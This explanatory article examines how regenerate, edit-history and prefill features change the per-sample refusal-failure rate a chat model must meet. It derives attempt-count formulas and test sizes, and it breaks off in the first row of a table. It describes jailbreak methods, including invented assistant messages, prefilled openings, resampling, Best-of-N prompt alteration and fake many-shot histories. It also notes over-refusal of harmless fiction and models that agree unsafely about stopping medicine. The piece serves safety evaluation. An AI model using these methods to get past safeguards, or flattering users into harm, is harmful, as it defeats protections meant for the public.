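# How regenerate, edit-history and prefill features change how robust a model must be

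## What regenerate, edit and prefill let a user do

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let a person exchange messages with a large language model, a program that continues text. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and the training usually works, but not always. How much the remaining failures matter depends partly on the product around the model. Many products let the user ask for another answer to the same message, rewrite earlier parts of the conversation, or write the first words of the model's reply. A model that gives a forbidden answer once in ten thousand tries looks safe if each user gets one try, but much less safe if users can retry as often as they like. If the user can also write some of the model's words, the one-in-ten-thousand rate may no longer apply.

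### How a chat model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ within a few words and produce quite different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At zero the answers hardly vary, but chat products normally run with some randomness. Each answer produced this way is called a sample. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

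The model also has no separate record of who wrote what. Before each reply, the software puts the whole conversation into one long text, with a label before each message for its speaker, and the model continues after the last label. Developers could see this directly in an older format that Anthropic documented. They wrote the chat as a single string, with any standing instructions at the top, a label before the human's message, and a label for the assistant at the end. Newer interfaces put the messages into separate fields, but the model still receives one sequence, and nothing in it proves that the model wrote the words after an assistant label.

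For the same reason, it matters where the text comes from. Businesses and programmers reach a model through an API, an interface that their own software calls. The API is usually stateless, which means the provider's model keeps nothing between requests and the customer resends the whole conversation each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes "stateless multi-turn conversations", and in Google's *Generating content* the main field of a request holds the conversation history and the latest message.

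### What counts as a failure

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. If the model should have refused but a sample contains the forbidden content, that sample is a failure. The per-sample failure rate, p, is the probability of a failure for a given prompt and context, so it can differ enormously from one conversation to another. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are elaborate, but a user with a regenerate button may only need to make the request plainly and keep regenerating until the model answers it.

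A person or another model has to decide which samples are failures. This takes judgment because some answers open with a refusal and then supply the content, while others sound cooperative but contain nothing usable. A strict judge and a lenient one will report different values of p for the same model.

### Regenerate

Regenerate produces a new answer to an unchanged conversation. People mostly use it because the first answer was dull or wrong, or because they want several to choose from. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot chat* (2025), which introduced editing and reloading in a coding assistant, advises users to switch between versions of an answer to see which works best.

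Chat apps differ in how far back a user can regenerate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a user could retry any response in a conversation or branch into a new chat from an earlier point. In the Gemini app, a signed-in user can redo only the most recent response, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. But for some prompts the app also keeps alternative drafts of the latest answer, as Google's *Use Gemini Apps* explains, so one prompt can yield several samples before the user regenerates anything. When a user regenerates an answer from the middle of a chat, Cloudscape, a design system for web interfaces, prescribes deleting every later message, so the new response is based only on the conversation up to that point.

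These rules also change between versions and platforms. In the forum thread *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, from the period of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, a ChatGPT user complained that after sending a new message, they could no longer edit or retry earlier ones. Another user replied that the mobile app still allowed edits if it wasn't updated. According to the later GPT-5.5 help article, users could do both for any message. Its successor, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, has no instructions on either. Anyone judging a product against a requirement has to test the version people actually have on each platform, and test again after updates.

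Over an API, a customer's program can regenerate a response by sending the same request again, and it can do this thousands of times if the account's limits permit.

### History editing

History editing means changing earlier messages before the model continues, and it matters a great deal whose messages the user can change. Chat apps now commonly let people edit their own messages to fix a typo, add context they forgot, or clear up a misunderstanding without starting over. ChatGPT under GPT-5.5 let users edit any message they had sent, and the Gemini app lets them revise a prompt and then generates a new answer. In the Claude app, users can edit and retry previous messages even after the model has ended a conversation and they can no longer send new messages in that chat. Editing creates a new branch, which Anthropic allows so that people do not lose long conversations. Optimizely's *Manage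 a conversation in Opal Chat* describes a similar branching design for a business assistant, in which users can edit any message they have sent and the product keeps the original wording and its first response.

Changing the model's messages is mainly something developers can do, and a stateless API needs no special feature for it because the developer sends the conversation history with each request. OpenAI's guide has an example of building a past conversation by hand, a knock-knock joke in which the developer writes both sides, including a "Who's there?" that no model produced. Google has a similar example in which the chat begins with a prewritten greeting from the model. The practice has ordinary, legitimate uses, such as resuming a saved chat, trimming one that has grown too long, or showing the model sample answers to imitate. Developers can also invent very long histories, since Anthropic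 accepts up to 100,000 messages in a single request.

Providers also offer to store the history themselves. OpenAI lets customers refer to a stored conversation or to the previous response by its identifier, and Anthropic has a comparable feature named Threads. Google's Interactions API also keeps the history on the server, according to *Multi-turn Conversation (Interactions)*, documentation from Agno, which makes software for AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic customers can still write the history by hand if they prefer.

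Whether users can edit the assistant's messages or only their own matters for security. In Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, Mark Russinovich describes an attack that inserts an invented assistant message into the conversation history, and notes that most providers rely on the client to send that history. Copilot and ChatGPT keep it on their own servers, so the attack fails there. Their users can still rewrite their own messages wherever the app permits it, which gives them some influence over the model, though less than editing the assistant's messages would.

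### Prefill

Prefill is text the user places at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. In Anthropic's API, the customer does this by ending the request with an unfinished assistant message. In the documentation's example, the customer asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun and begins the reply up to an opening bracket, so the model continues with a letter. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude’s response*, recommends prefill for skipping preambles, forcing a format such as JSON (a standard layout for data that programs read) and keeping a character consistent in role-play.

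Prefill is less widely available than it was. Anthropic's API now returns an error if a request uses prefill on a model that does not support it, and these models include Claude 4.6 and later, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The one narrow exception applies when a model stops partway through an answer for policy reasons. The customer may then receive a token for retrying on another eligible model, which can authorise a single prefill containing the partial text the first model had written, but not an opening the customer made up. The token lasts five minutes and requires the rest of the request to stay the same.

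A playground is a provider's web page for trying out a model without writing code. What a user can do there depends on which fields the page exposes. If it lets the user add or change an assistant message, someone who can't program has much of the control that the API gives a developer. Some chat apps come close through other features. Msty's *Responses*, the manual for one of them, describes a command that continues an answer that broke off, and a later version of the app has a command for editing a message as a new branch. If a product lets the user both edit the model's answer and continue it, the two commands together amount to prefill.

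Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so no provider decides which of these features to offer. The user writes the entire text, including the role labels, and can draw as many samples as the hardware allows. Microsoft acknowledges that invented history is hard to prevent with these models without redesigning their input to accept cryptographic signatures.

### More draws or changed conditions

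Regenerating draws another sample from the same distribution, so it does not change p, the probability that a single response fails. Each new draw raises the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N for N independent draws. Prefill and history editing can change p itself because they change the text on which the model conditions.

A little algebra shows how large that change can be. Write x for the conversation and s for a possible opening of the reply, of some fixed length in tokens. The ordinary failure rate is an average over all the openings the model might write:

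p(x) = Σ P(s | x) · p(x, s)

Here P(s | x) is the chance that the model opens with s by itself, and p(x, s) is the chance of a failure after that opening. Suppose the model would write a certain opening once in a million samples, and would give the forbidden answer half the time after it. That opening adds only 0.0000005 to p(x). A user who can only regenerate would need two million draws on average to get a failure through that opening, while a user who can prefill it would need an average of two.

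It follows that p(x, s) can be no larger than p(x) / P(s | x). A very low measured p(x) therefore gives some assurance about openings that the model often writes. For openings rarer than p(x) itself, the bound exceeds one and is uninformative, and those are the openings an attacker would try. The same reasoning applies to an invented assistant message earlier in the conversation. Both cases assume that the product feeds the user's text to the model exactly as if the model had written it. That assumption can fail for models that reason at length before they answer, and Anthropic's older guide limited prefill to modes without such extended thinking. Editing one's own message simply produces a different prompt with its own p, usually a prompt that the user could have typed in the first place.

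A user can regenerate a reply until an unusually forthcoming one appears, continue from there, and do the same at the next turn. After a few rounds, the model is conditioning on several of its own atypical replies. A provider that stores the conversation would find no forged replies, since the model generated all of them, but the failure rate at the final turn may be far above the rate measured on typical conversations.

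A regenerated response may also come from a different model. Under GPT-5.5, OpenAI moved ChatGPT Plus and Go users to a smaller version of the model after 160 messages in three hours. Anthropic customers can opt into a list of substitute models, which the server tries in order when the requested model declines for policy reasons. A different model has a different p, so testing only the main model does not cover these redraws.

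Attack studies can also mix the two effects. Microsoft's testers inserted an invented assistant message, repeated each attempt up to five times per model, and counted a success if any trial performed the task, with people checking the outputs. The results therefore combine the effect of the invented message with the effect of up to five draws. For requests that a model almost never answers, five plain draws would add almost nothing, so the successes can be attributed to the invented message. For milder requests, such as a rant full of swearing, the cause is less clear, and a tester would want to run the same five draws without the invented message for comparison.

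### Who is drawing

How much these features matter depends on the user. Most people who see a failure do so by accident, when they ask something ordinary or borderline and get one bad answer. For them the relevant quantity is p multiplied by traffic. If p is one in 100,000 and the model receives ten million such prompts a day, about a hundred people a day will see a failure. Removing the regenerate button would not help them and might make things worse, since they would use it to get a better answer.

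A user can also regenerate answers until the model agrees with them. For example, someone asks whether it is fine to stop taking a medicine, is told to see a doctor first, and tries again until an answer says yes. This person isn't attacking the model and may not realize they are selecting an answer, but they act on the most agreeable one, which sounds as authoritative as the others. A single sample is probably much more likely to fail in this way than to give weapons instructions, so a few tries can be enough. OpenAI gives free users of ChatGPT unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, which a worried question about medicine seems unlikely to trigger.

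Most robustness requirements are aimed at users who deliberately seek a forbidden answer. Such a user can automate the sampling, will use whichever feature raises p the most, and can then regenerate on top of it. How much this helps depends largely on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. Someone who wants a working synthesis but knows no chemistry may collect twenty cooperative replies that contradict one another and have no way to choose among them. An attacker who wants malicious code can run each sample to see whether it works, a test at least as good as the developer's, so one success among thousands of failures is as useful as an answer on the first try.

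## From the number of attempts to a target per sample

A determined user needs only one successful attempt, so a robustness requirement has to cover the whole run of attempts. Whoever sets it chooses how many attempts to plan for and the highest acceptable chance that any of them succeeds, then uses those two numbers to calculate the highest failure rate allowed per sample.

### The formula and its inverse

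Suppose a user keeps regenerating the reply to an unchanged conversation, and each sample fails with probability p. A sample is safe with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all N of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model fails on average once in 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over ten attempts and 63% over 1,000. The second figure is below 100% because failures are spread unevenly across users. Some users who try 1,000 times get two or three failures, and 37% get none. Half of the users will have succeeded by attempt 693.

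To set a requirement, run the formula backwards. If q is the highest acceptable chance that the user succeeds within N attempts, then 1 − (1 − p)^N can be at most q, which rearranges to

p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N)

When q is small, the right-hand side is very close to q/N. Using q/N is also safe because it is never looser than the exact figure. At q = 1%, the two differ by about half a percent, far less than any test could detect.

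In this example, a product's provider accepts a 1% chance that a determined user gets a particular forbidden answer. The last column of the table is for the question of proof, which comes later.

| Attempts (N) | Highest acceptable p | User's chance of success if p is 1 in 1,000 | Clean samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
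| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 99.995% | 3 million |

A model that fails once in 1,000 samples is therefore robust enough against someone who clicks regenerate ten times, but not against someone who uses a script to draw thousands of samples.

The model has to meet the target in the worst context the user can create. If the product allows prefill, and some opening makes the model comply half the time, the model misses the target on the first attempt, so limiting regeneration won't help.

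The formula also shows why a published attack success rate means little without its N. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, note that people who write "ASR" with no number usually mean ASR@1, one attempt per harmful request. For attacks that allow many queries, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual measure counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the whole query budget. The paper proposes a score that gives less credit to slower successes. That score helps in comparing attacks, but someone with a target to check still needs the plain success rate at the N they planned for.

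### How many attempts to plan for

N is the number of samples a user can realistically draw in pursuit of one answer, across all their conversations and accounts. Money, time and usage limits each cap this number, and N is the lowest of the three caps.

Money does little to limit the number of attempts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. At those rates, a request of 200 tokens with a full answer of 800 tokens, or about 600 words, costs about 3.4 cents. But an attacker on a well-trained model mostly pays for refusals, which are short. A refusal of 100 tokens costs about half a cent, so 10,000 of them cost $56, or more if the model reasons at length before refusing. Smaller models cost much less. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at an eighth of those rates, with a further 50% discount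 for customers who send requests in bulk and can wait for the results. Attackers can usually wait, so 10,000 refusals from Haiku would cost them about $3.50.

Time limits how many samples a person can collect more than it limits a program. Someone who clicks regenerate, waits and skims the result might take 30 seconds each time, which gives 120 samples an hour and a few hundred in an evening. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports about ten seconds for each API call. At that speed, a program making one call at a time gets 1,000 samples in under three hours and 10,000 in a little over a day. If it makes 20 calls at once, it gets 10,000 in less than an hour and a half. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker like this, who automates the sampling and sends thousands of attempts in parallel.

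Usage limits also restrict N, the number of attempts. Under GPT-5.5, ChatGPT Plus allowed 160 messages per three hours before switching to a smaller model, or 1,280 a day if each redraw counts as a message. Anthropic sets API limits by usage tier and negotiates higher ones with customers who ask. A tester should take the highest limit a stranger can reach without an identity check and multiply it by the number of days and accounts an attacker might plausibly use. Closing accounts that keep making forbidden requests can greatly reduce N if the provider notices them in time.

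N is therefore probably between a hundred and a few thousand for a chat app with no API. For an API it is 10,000 or more, and the provider's own limits may be the only thing keeping it below a million.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would spend on a different route. The team, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on leading models, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They then estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the requests in one of those areas. Random search would find one for about $58 against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost at no less than $14,200.

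These figures affect N because an attacker will take the cheaper route. At half a cent per refusal, $58 buys roughly 10,000 redraws. If a model has a $58 jailbreak, there is little point in holding its plain-prompt failure rate to a standard meant for 100,000 redraws until the jailbreak is fixed, since anyone with that much patience would do better to look for the jailbreak. If a model has no cheap jailbreak, $14,200 would buy about 2.5 million redraws, and a 1% tolerance would require p below about 4 in a billion. However, the FAR.AI estimates assume an attacker who has the team's own tools, while regenerating needs no tools or skill.

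### When one success serves many people

The calculation so far treats each user separately. Suppose 1,000 people want the same forbidden answer, and each makes 1,000 attempts on a model that meets the target of 1 in 100,000 per sample. Each person has a 1% chance of getting the answer, but the chance that at least one of them gets it is 99.996%.

Whether that matters depends on the answer. If someone wants a threatening letter to a particular neighbour, another user's success is no use to them. The provider should expect about ten such letters from 1,000 determined users and can decide whether ten is tolerable. A recipe is different, because the first person to get it can post it. For practical purposes the 1,000 users are then one attacker with a million attempts. If M users each make N attempts, the target becomes

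p ≤ q/(M × N)

which here is 1 in 100 million. The attackers don't need to organise themselves for this to apply. They only need somewhere to publish.

Users after the same answer will word their requests differently, so in reality each attempt has its own failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, handle this by multiplying together the chances that each query stays safe and subtracting the product from one:

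1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

They found that this total can be high even when no single query has a high failure rate, so a search for one dangerous prompt could find nothing even if the model is quite likely to fail on at least one query. A target that keeps the sum of the separate rates at or below q is enough.

### How much risk to tolerate

Nobody can calculate q from the model, because q depends on how bad a success would be, how many people are trying, and what they could get elsewhere.

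In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith list considerations that apply well here: how severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, whether the information is freely available anyway, and whether the only person at risk is the one who asked. They also suggest imagining the same message arriving from 1,000 different users and choosing a response that suits the whole group. They argue that some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse everyone, even if only one asker in a thousand, or one in a million, could do harm with the answer.

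Those numbers are the share of askers who are dangerous. They help decide whether the model should refuse at all, and shouldn't be used for q. Once that decision is made, the tolerated risk q is the share of persistent dangerous askers who may succeed. One way to set q is to divide an acceptable number of successes a year by the number of determined users expected. If a provider expects 100 people a year to pursue a recipe for a mass-casualty weapon, and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them gets it, q for each person is 0.01%. If each person makes 1,000 attempts, p has to stay below 1 in 10 million.

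For this kind of harm, Askell and Carlsmith say the model should never give serious help. That is a sensible instruction, but it can't be used as a test criterion. Because tokens are sampled at random, almost any text has some chance of appearing, and no finite number of clean samples can show that the rate of serious help is zero. Someone therefore still has to choose a target rate above zero.

A rude reply is at the other end of the scale. A person who regenerates 1,000 times until the model insults them wanted the insult, so the provider can leave q close to 100%. The more important case is a customer who asks about a refund and gets abuse. Preventing that calls for a limit on p in ordinary conversations, perhaps 1 in 10,000, with no adjustment for the number of attempts. If the provider applied the recipe's target to rudeness, the model would be trained so hard to avoid giving offence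 that it would probably refuse a good deal of harmless comedy and fiction.

The product with the 1% tolerance falls in between. That tolerance might suit a convincing scam message, where each success does limited harm and the user could write something similar without help. If an output filter checks what the model writes, the target applies to what gets past both the model and the filter, so the model's own failure rate can be higher.

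### What it takes to prove the target

Testers can draw samples and count failures, but with a good model they will usually count none. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of n clean samples in a row is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is 5% or less and all n samples are clean, either the true rate is below p or the tester got a result that had at most a one-in-twenty chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs 299,572 clean samples in a row.

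*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators call for the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. The rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the number of patients in the subgroup. Likewise, a tester who draws 300,000 clean samples from a model, spread evenly over 300 kinds of forbidden request, has only 1,000 samples of each kind, and can say only that the failure rate for any one kind is probably below 1 in 333.

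Substituting q/N for p turns the rule into n ≈ 3N/q. With a 1% tolerance (q = 0.01), the tester needs 300 times as many samples as the attacker has attempts. The tester can also run this test by simulating 300 determined users, each with the full attempt budget, and requiring that none succeeds.

Existing tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. AdvBench, one of the two best-known sets of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails once in 1,000 samples, 100 times the rate allowed by the 1,000-attempt target, would still pass 520 independent trials 59% of the time. The FAR.AI team came closer to testing regenerate itself. In its baseline, the team put each harmful request to the model ten times without any jailbreak and counted the request as answered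 if any of the ten outputs complied. For the 360 requests in the team's final round of jailbreak tests, that would make 3,600 samples. If none of them complied, the result would support a claim that the model fails at most about once in 1,200 samples for the average request, which is just enough for a user who makes ten attempts.

Kaur argues that below a certain failure rate nobody can run a large enough test, and that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests. With a ceiling of 100,000 independent trials, that rate is about 1 in 70,000. The ceiling seems right for distinct prompts, which people have to write and check, but it is too low for repeated samples of one conversation, which are what a regenerate target concerns. At the list prices above, 300,000 refusals from Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $1,700, and a developer pays less than list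 price for its own model. But testing each of a hundred forbidden requests in three ways (plainly, with a prefilled opening and with an invented history) would cost about $500,000 at list price, and ten times that for a target of one in a million.

A model must also be much better than the target to pass the test reliably. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of producing 300,000 clean samples. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million, 28 times lower than the target. A developer whose model narrowly fails will be tempted to repeat the test until it comes out clean, just as an attacker uses the regenerate button until the model fails. It is better to allow for bad luck in advance by planning a test that permits one failure, which takes about 474,000 samples for the same confidence.

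Severe harms may call for more confidence as well as a lower q. Kaur bases the standard of evidence on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and the tester starts out undecided between a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and half that. Then it takes about 920,000 samples without a failure to justify release.

All of this assumes that a sample with no flagged failures contains none. Timm and colleagues had people check 600 of their automated judge's verdicts. A second review of the disagreements showed that the judge had missed 58 of 246 real failures, or 24%. At that miss rate, a test that needs 300,000 samples would need 392,000. The judge had also flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers. The same rate over 300,000 refusals would produce nearly 7,000 false alarms, and people would have to read all of them because the target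 allows only about three real failures. The checked answers came from jailbreak attempts, and plain refusals are probably easier to judge. Still, when failures are this rare, a judge can pick out answers for people to review, but the number it flags is not a measurement of p.

### Where the assumptions break down

The formula assumes that samples are independent, which holds for plain regeneration as long as the software makes a fresh random choice each time. If the product reuses stored answers or runs at a temperature near zero, later attempts may only repeat the first. In test results, ASR@N then rises for a few attempts and levels off. The q/N target remains safe because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the chances on each attempt, even if the attempts are not independent.

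The opposite error is more dangerous. When a user reads each refusal and rewords the request, p may rise as they learn. If it does, the chance of at least one success grows faster than the formula predicts from the first few attempts. Measuring p on the original wording would miss this, so the tester has to let a person or a program adapt and count each full campaign as one trial. Kaur makes the same point about evidence. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred greatly overstates how well the model has been tested.

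Testers have a related problem when they pool prompts, because samples from similar prompts tend to fail together and so carry less information than their number suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group correlate. With 25 samples per group and a correlation of 0.1, 300,000 samples carry as much information as about 88,000 independent ones. If the tester draws 1,000 samples from each of 300 prompts, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces that to about 27,000. The correction is approximate. It applies to any claim about requests in general, because p varies so much between them, but not to a claim about one fixed conversation, where every draw counts in full.

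Kaur describes a test in the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The developers drew five samples for each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful response. For one of the four, about half of the samples were harmful. The card doesn't give the number of harmful samples among all 1,640, so a reader can work out the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per sample, which is the rate a regenerate target limits.

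A noisy judge can produce the same rising curve as a weak model. Feng and colleagues treat the judge's randomness as part of each attempt. This simplifies the mathematics, but the judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers at random, a model that never fails will appear to have an ASR@100 of 90%. Someone should read the samples the judge counted as successful attacks before trusting a curve that climbs steadily with N.

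If a user recognises only one good answer in five, their chance of success is the formula's result with p/5 in place of p, and a test with an expert judge overstates the danger from that user. The FAR.AI team scored whether answers were specific and usable but did not directly check whether they were accurate, so some of its successes might have been useless to an amateur. Loosening a target for this reason would require good evidence about who the users are, since an amateur who posts a batch of candidate recipes online may find a chemist to pick the right one.

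The last assumption is that a sample either contains the forbidden answer or doesn't. Askell and Carlsmith warn about users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and regenerating can have a similar effect without any planning. Suppose an answer has five essential parts, and each sample has a 1% chance of containing any given part, independently of the others. The chance that one sample contains all five is 1 in 10 billion, so even 300,000 samples would almost certainly not include a complete answer. But after 500 samples, the user has a 97% chance of having seen every part. A judge who scores samples one at a time will report no failures. To catch this, the judge has to read everything that one simulated user has collected and decide whether it adds up to the forbidden answer.

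## Measuring how failures mount up over repeated samples

A target for p applies to one conversation at a time, but published tests usually report an average over many harmful requests. Suppose two models both score about 1% when testers try each request once. The first has a 1% chance of answering any request in the test, so a user who tries each request 1,000 times will get answers to nearly all of them. The second always answers 1% of the requests and never answers the rest, so the same user will get answers to only that 1%.

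The two models also need different remedies. Limiting users to ten attempts would cut their success rate on the model that fails evenly across requests from nearly 100% to under 10%. The limit wouldn't help with the model that always answers a few requests, because those failures happen on the first attempt, but its developer has only a few requests to fix. A large test can tell the models apart by sampling just two responses to each request. The evenly failing model will fail both times on one request in 10,000, and the other model on one in 100.

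Real models fall somewhere in between. For a given average failure rate, the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N across requests is highest when every request has the same rate, so putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of requests that a patient user can break. It also understates the danger from the worst requests. If one request in 100 has a failure rate of 1% and the others never fail, the average is 1 in 10,000, which meets the target for 100 attempts at a 1% tolerance. Yet a user who tries the weak request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

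### Varying the prompt and redrawing it

The best-known figures for repeated attempts come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that their developers have since replaced. The team took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent each one to a model up to 10,000 times. Each time, a program randomly altered the text by scrambling letters, switching capitals or changing characters. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. When the team sent each request to Sonnet once, unaltered, it answered only one of the 159 (0.6%). With 100 altered attempts per request, it answered 41%.

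A regenerate button doesn't alter the prompt, so these percentages overstate what a user could achieve with that button alone. To measure the difference, the team also sampled 500 answers to each request in its original wording. With 500 attempts per request, the altered prompts succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests across three leading models, 3.5 to 22 times as many as the original wording. The original wording therefore succeeded on roughly 3% to 19%.

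Arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose one wording in 100 makes the model comply half the time, and the other 99 never work. A user who picks a wording at random and regenerates 100 times has a 1% chance of success, because regenerating helps only if they picked the one wording that can work. If they pick a new wording at random for each attempt, the chance is 39%.

Hughes and colleagues found signs of this pattern when they took altered prompts that had worked once and sent each another 100 times. The prompts worked again 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. If every altered prompt had the same small chance of success, these would rarely have worked again, so much of the attack's success must have come from finding unusually effective wordings by chance. A user who can both edit and regenerate can exploit this by editing until a prompt works and then regenerating. If that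 prompt works 30% of the time, five regenerations give an 83% chance of at least one more harmful answer, which helps a user who needs several versions to compare.

An attack needs fewer attempts when the attacker can also invent conversation history. The team filled the context with 100 made-up exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then ran the same attack. On Sonnet, this cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of the requests from 6,000 to 274. A limit on attempts that looks safe for regenerate alone can therefore be far too high in a product that also accepts an edited history.

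Resampling an unchanged prompt can still get a weakly protected model to answer many harmful requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests unchanged to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and drew 100 answers to each. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. After 100 draws, a judge model following a detailed scoring guide counted 50% of the requests as answered, and one author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. If all 50 requests had the same failure rate, 42% after 100 draws would mean about one failure in 184 samples. A model with that rate would have about a three in four chance of showing no failures in a test that drew one answer to each of 50 requests.

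Temperature affects all of these numbers. The 100 draws from Llama 2 used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. Hughes and colleagues found that redrawing a plain request 500 times at temperature zero added very little. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that most jailbreak papers neither fix nor report the temperature, so their success rates are hard to compare. It also found that some models' answers vary even at zero. A tester should use the product's temperature, since a test at zero would miss most of the failures that the regenerate button adds.

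### Where the power law comes from

On a graph, the results for altered prompts followed a regular curve. For most models, Hughes and colleagues could describe the attack success rate with

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This relationship is a power law. When the success rate is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of requests that are still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor. If b is 0.3, the factor is two.

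This is puzzling because a single prompt's chance of surviving repeated attempts falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If p is 1%, the prompt has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference by going back to the Best-of-N data. They found that each prompt does follow its own exponential curve. The power law appears only in the average, because failure rates vary so much between prompts. After N attempts, a user has broken most of the prompts whose failure rate is well above 1/N and few of those whose rate is well below it. The share of prompts still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is therefore roughly the share with a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. In effect, a graph of ASR@N shows how failure rates are spread across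 the test prompts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved which distributions of per-prompt rates produce a power law. Under mild conditions, the exponent is b if and only if the density of prompts with rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. In the simplest case, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally common, and the share of prompts still unbroken after N samples is 1/(N + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of one.

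Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack's success rate against it rose faster than any power law because the attack broke every prompt within the budget, so no tail of very hard prompts slowed the average. Something similar should eventually happen in any finite test, because one prompt has to be the hardest, and the average failure rate falls exponentially once only a few prompts remain unbroken.

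Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. In tests on five small open models, the exponent drifted as N grew. Biroli fits the failure rates with a log-normal distribution, in which very low rates are rarer than a power law requires. If that is right, the unbroken share falls faster and faster, and extending a power law from a small test will underpredict failures at large N. Some Best-of-N forecasts did err in that direction. Predictions of attack success at 10,000 attempts, made from the first 1,000, missed by 4.4 percentage points on average for text and were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates. However, most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which chat product users can't do.

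### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

If testers have drawn at least N samples for each request, they can calculate ASR@N without a forecast. For a request with c failures in n samples, the chance that a random selection of N of those samples includes a failure is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N samples from n. Three failures in 1,000 samples give a 27% chance of success within 100 attempts. Averaging this figure over all requests gives ASR@100.

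For larger N, Feng and colleagues developed a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the failure rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α means that many requests have rates close to zero, and a small β means that many have rates close to one. The average rate is α/(α + β). The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is a product of N fractions:

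β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that a request which has survived so far also survives the next attempt. For large N, the formula simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. This is a power law again, with α as the exponent.

One of the team's simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average failure rate of 9.1%. The table compares that case with two extremes that have the same average.

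| Attempts per request | Every request fails 9.1% of the time | Beta distribution (α = 0.4, β = 4) | 9.1% of requests always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
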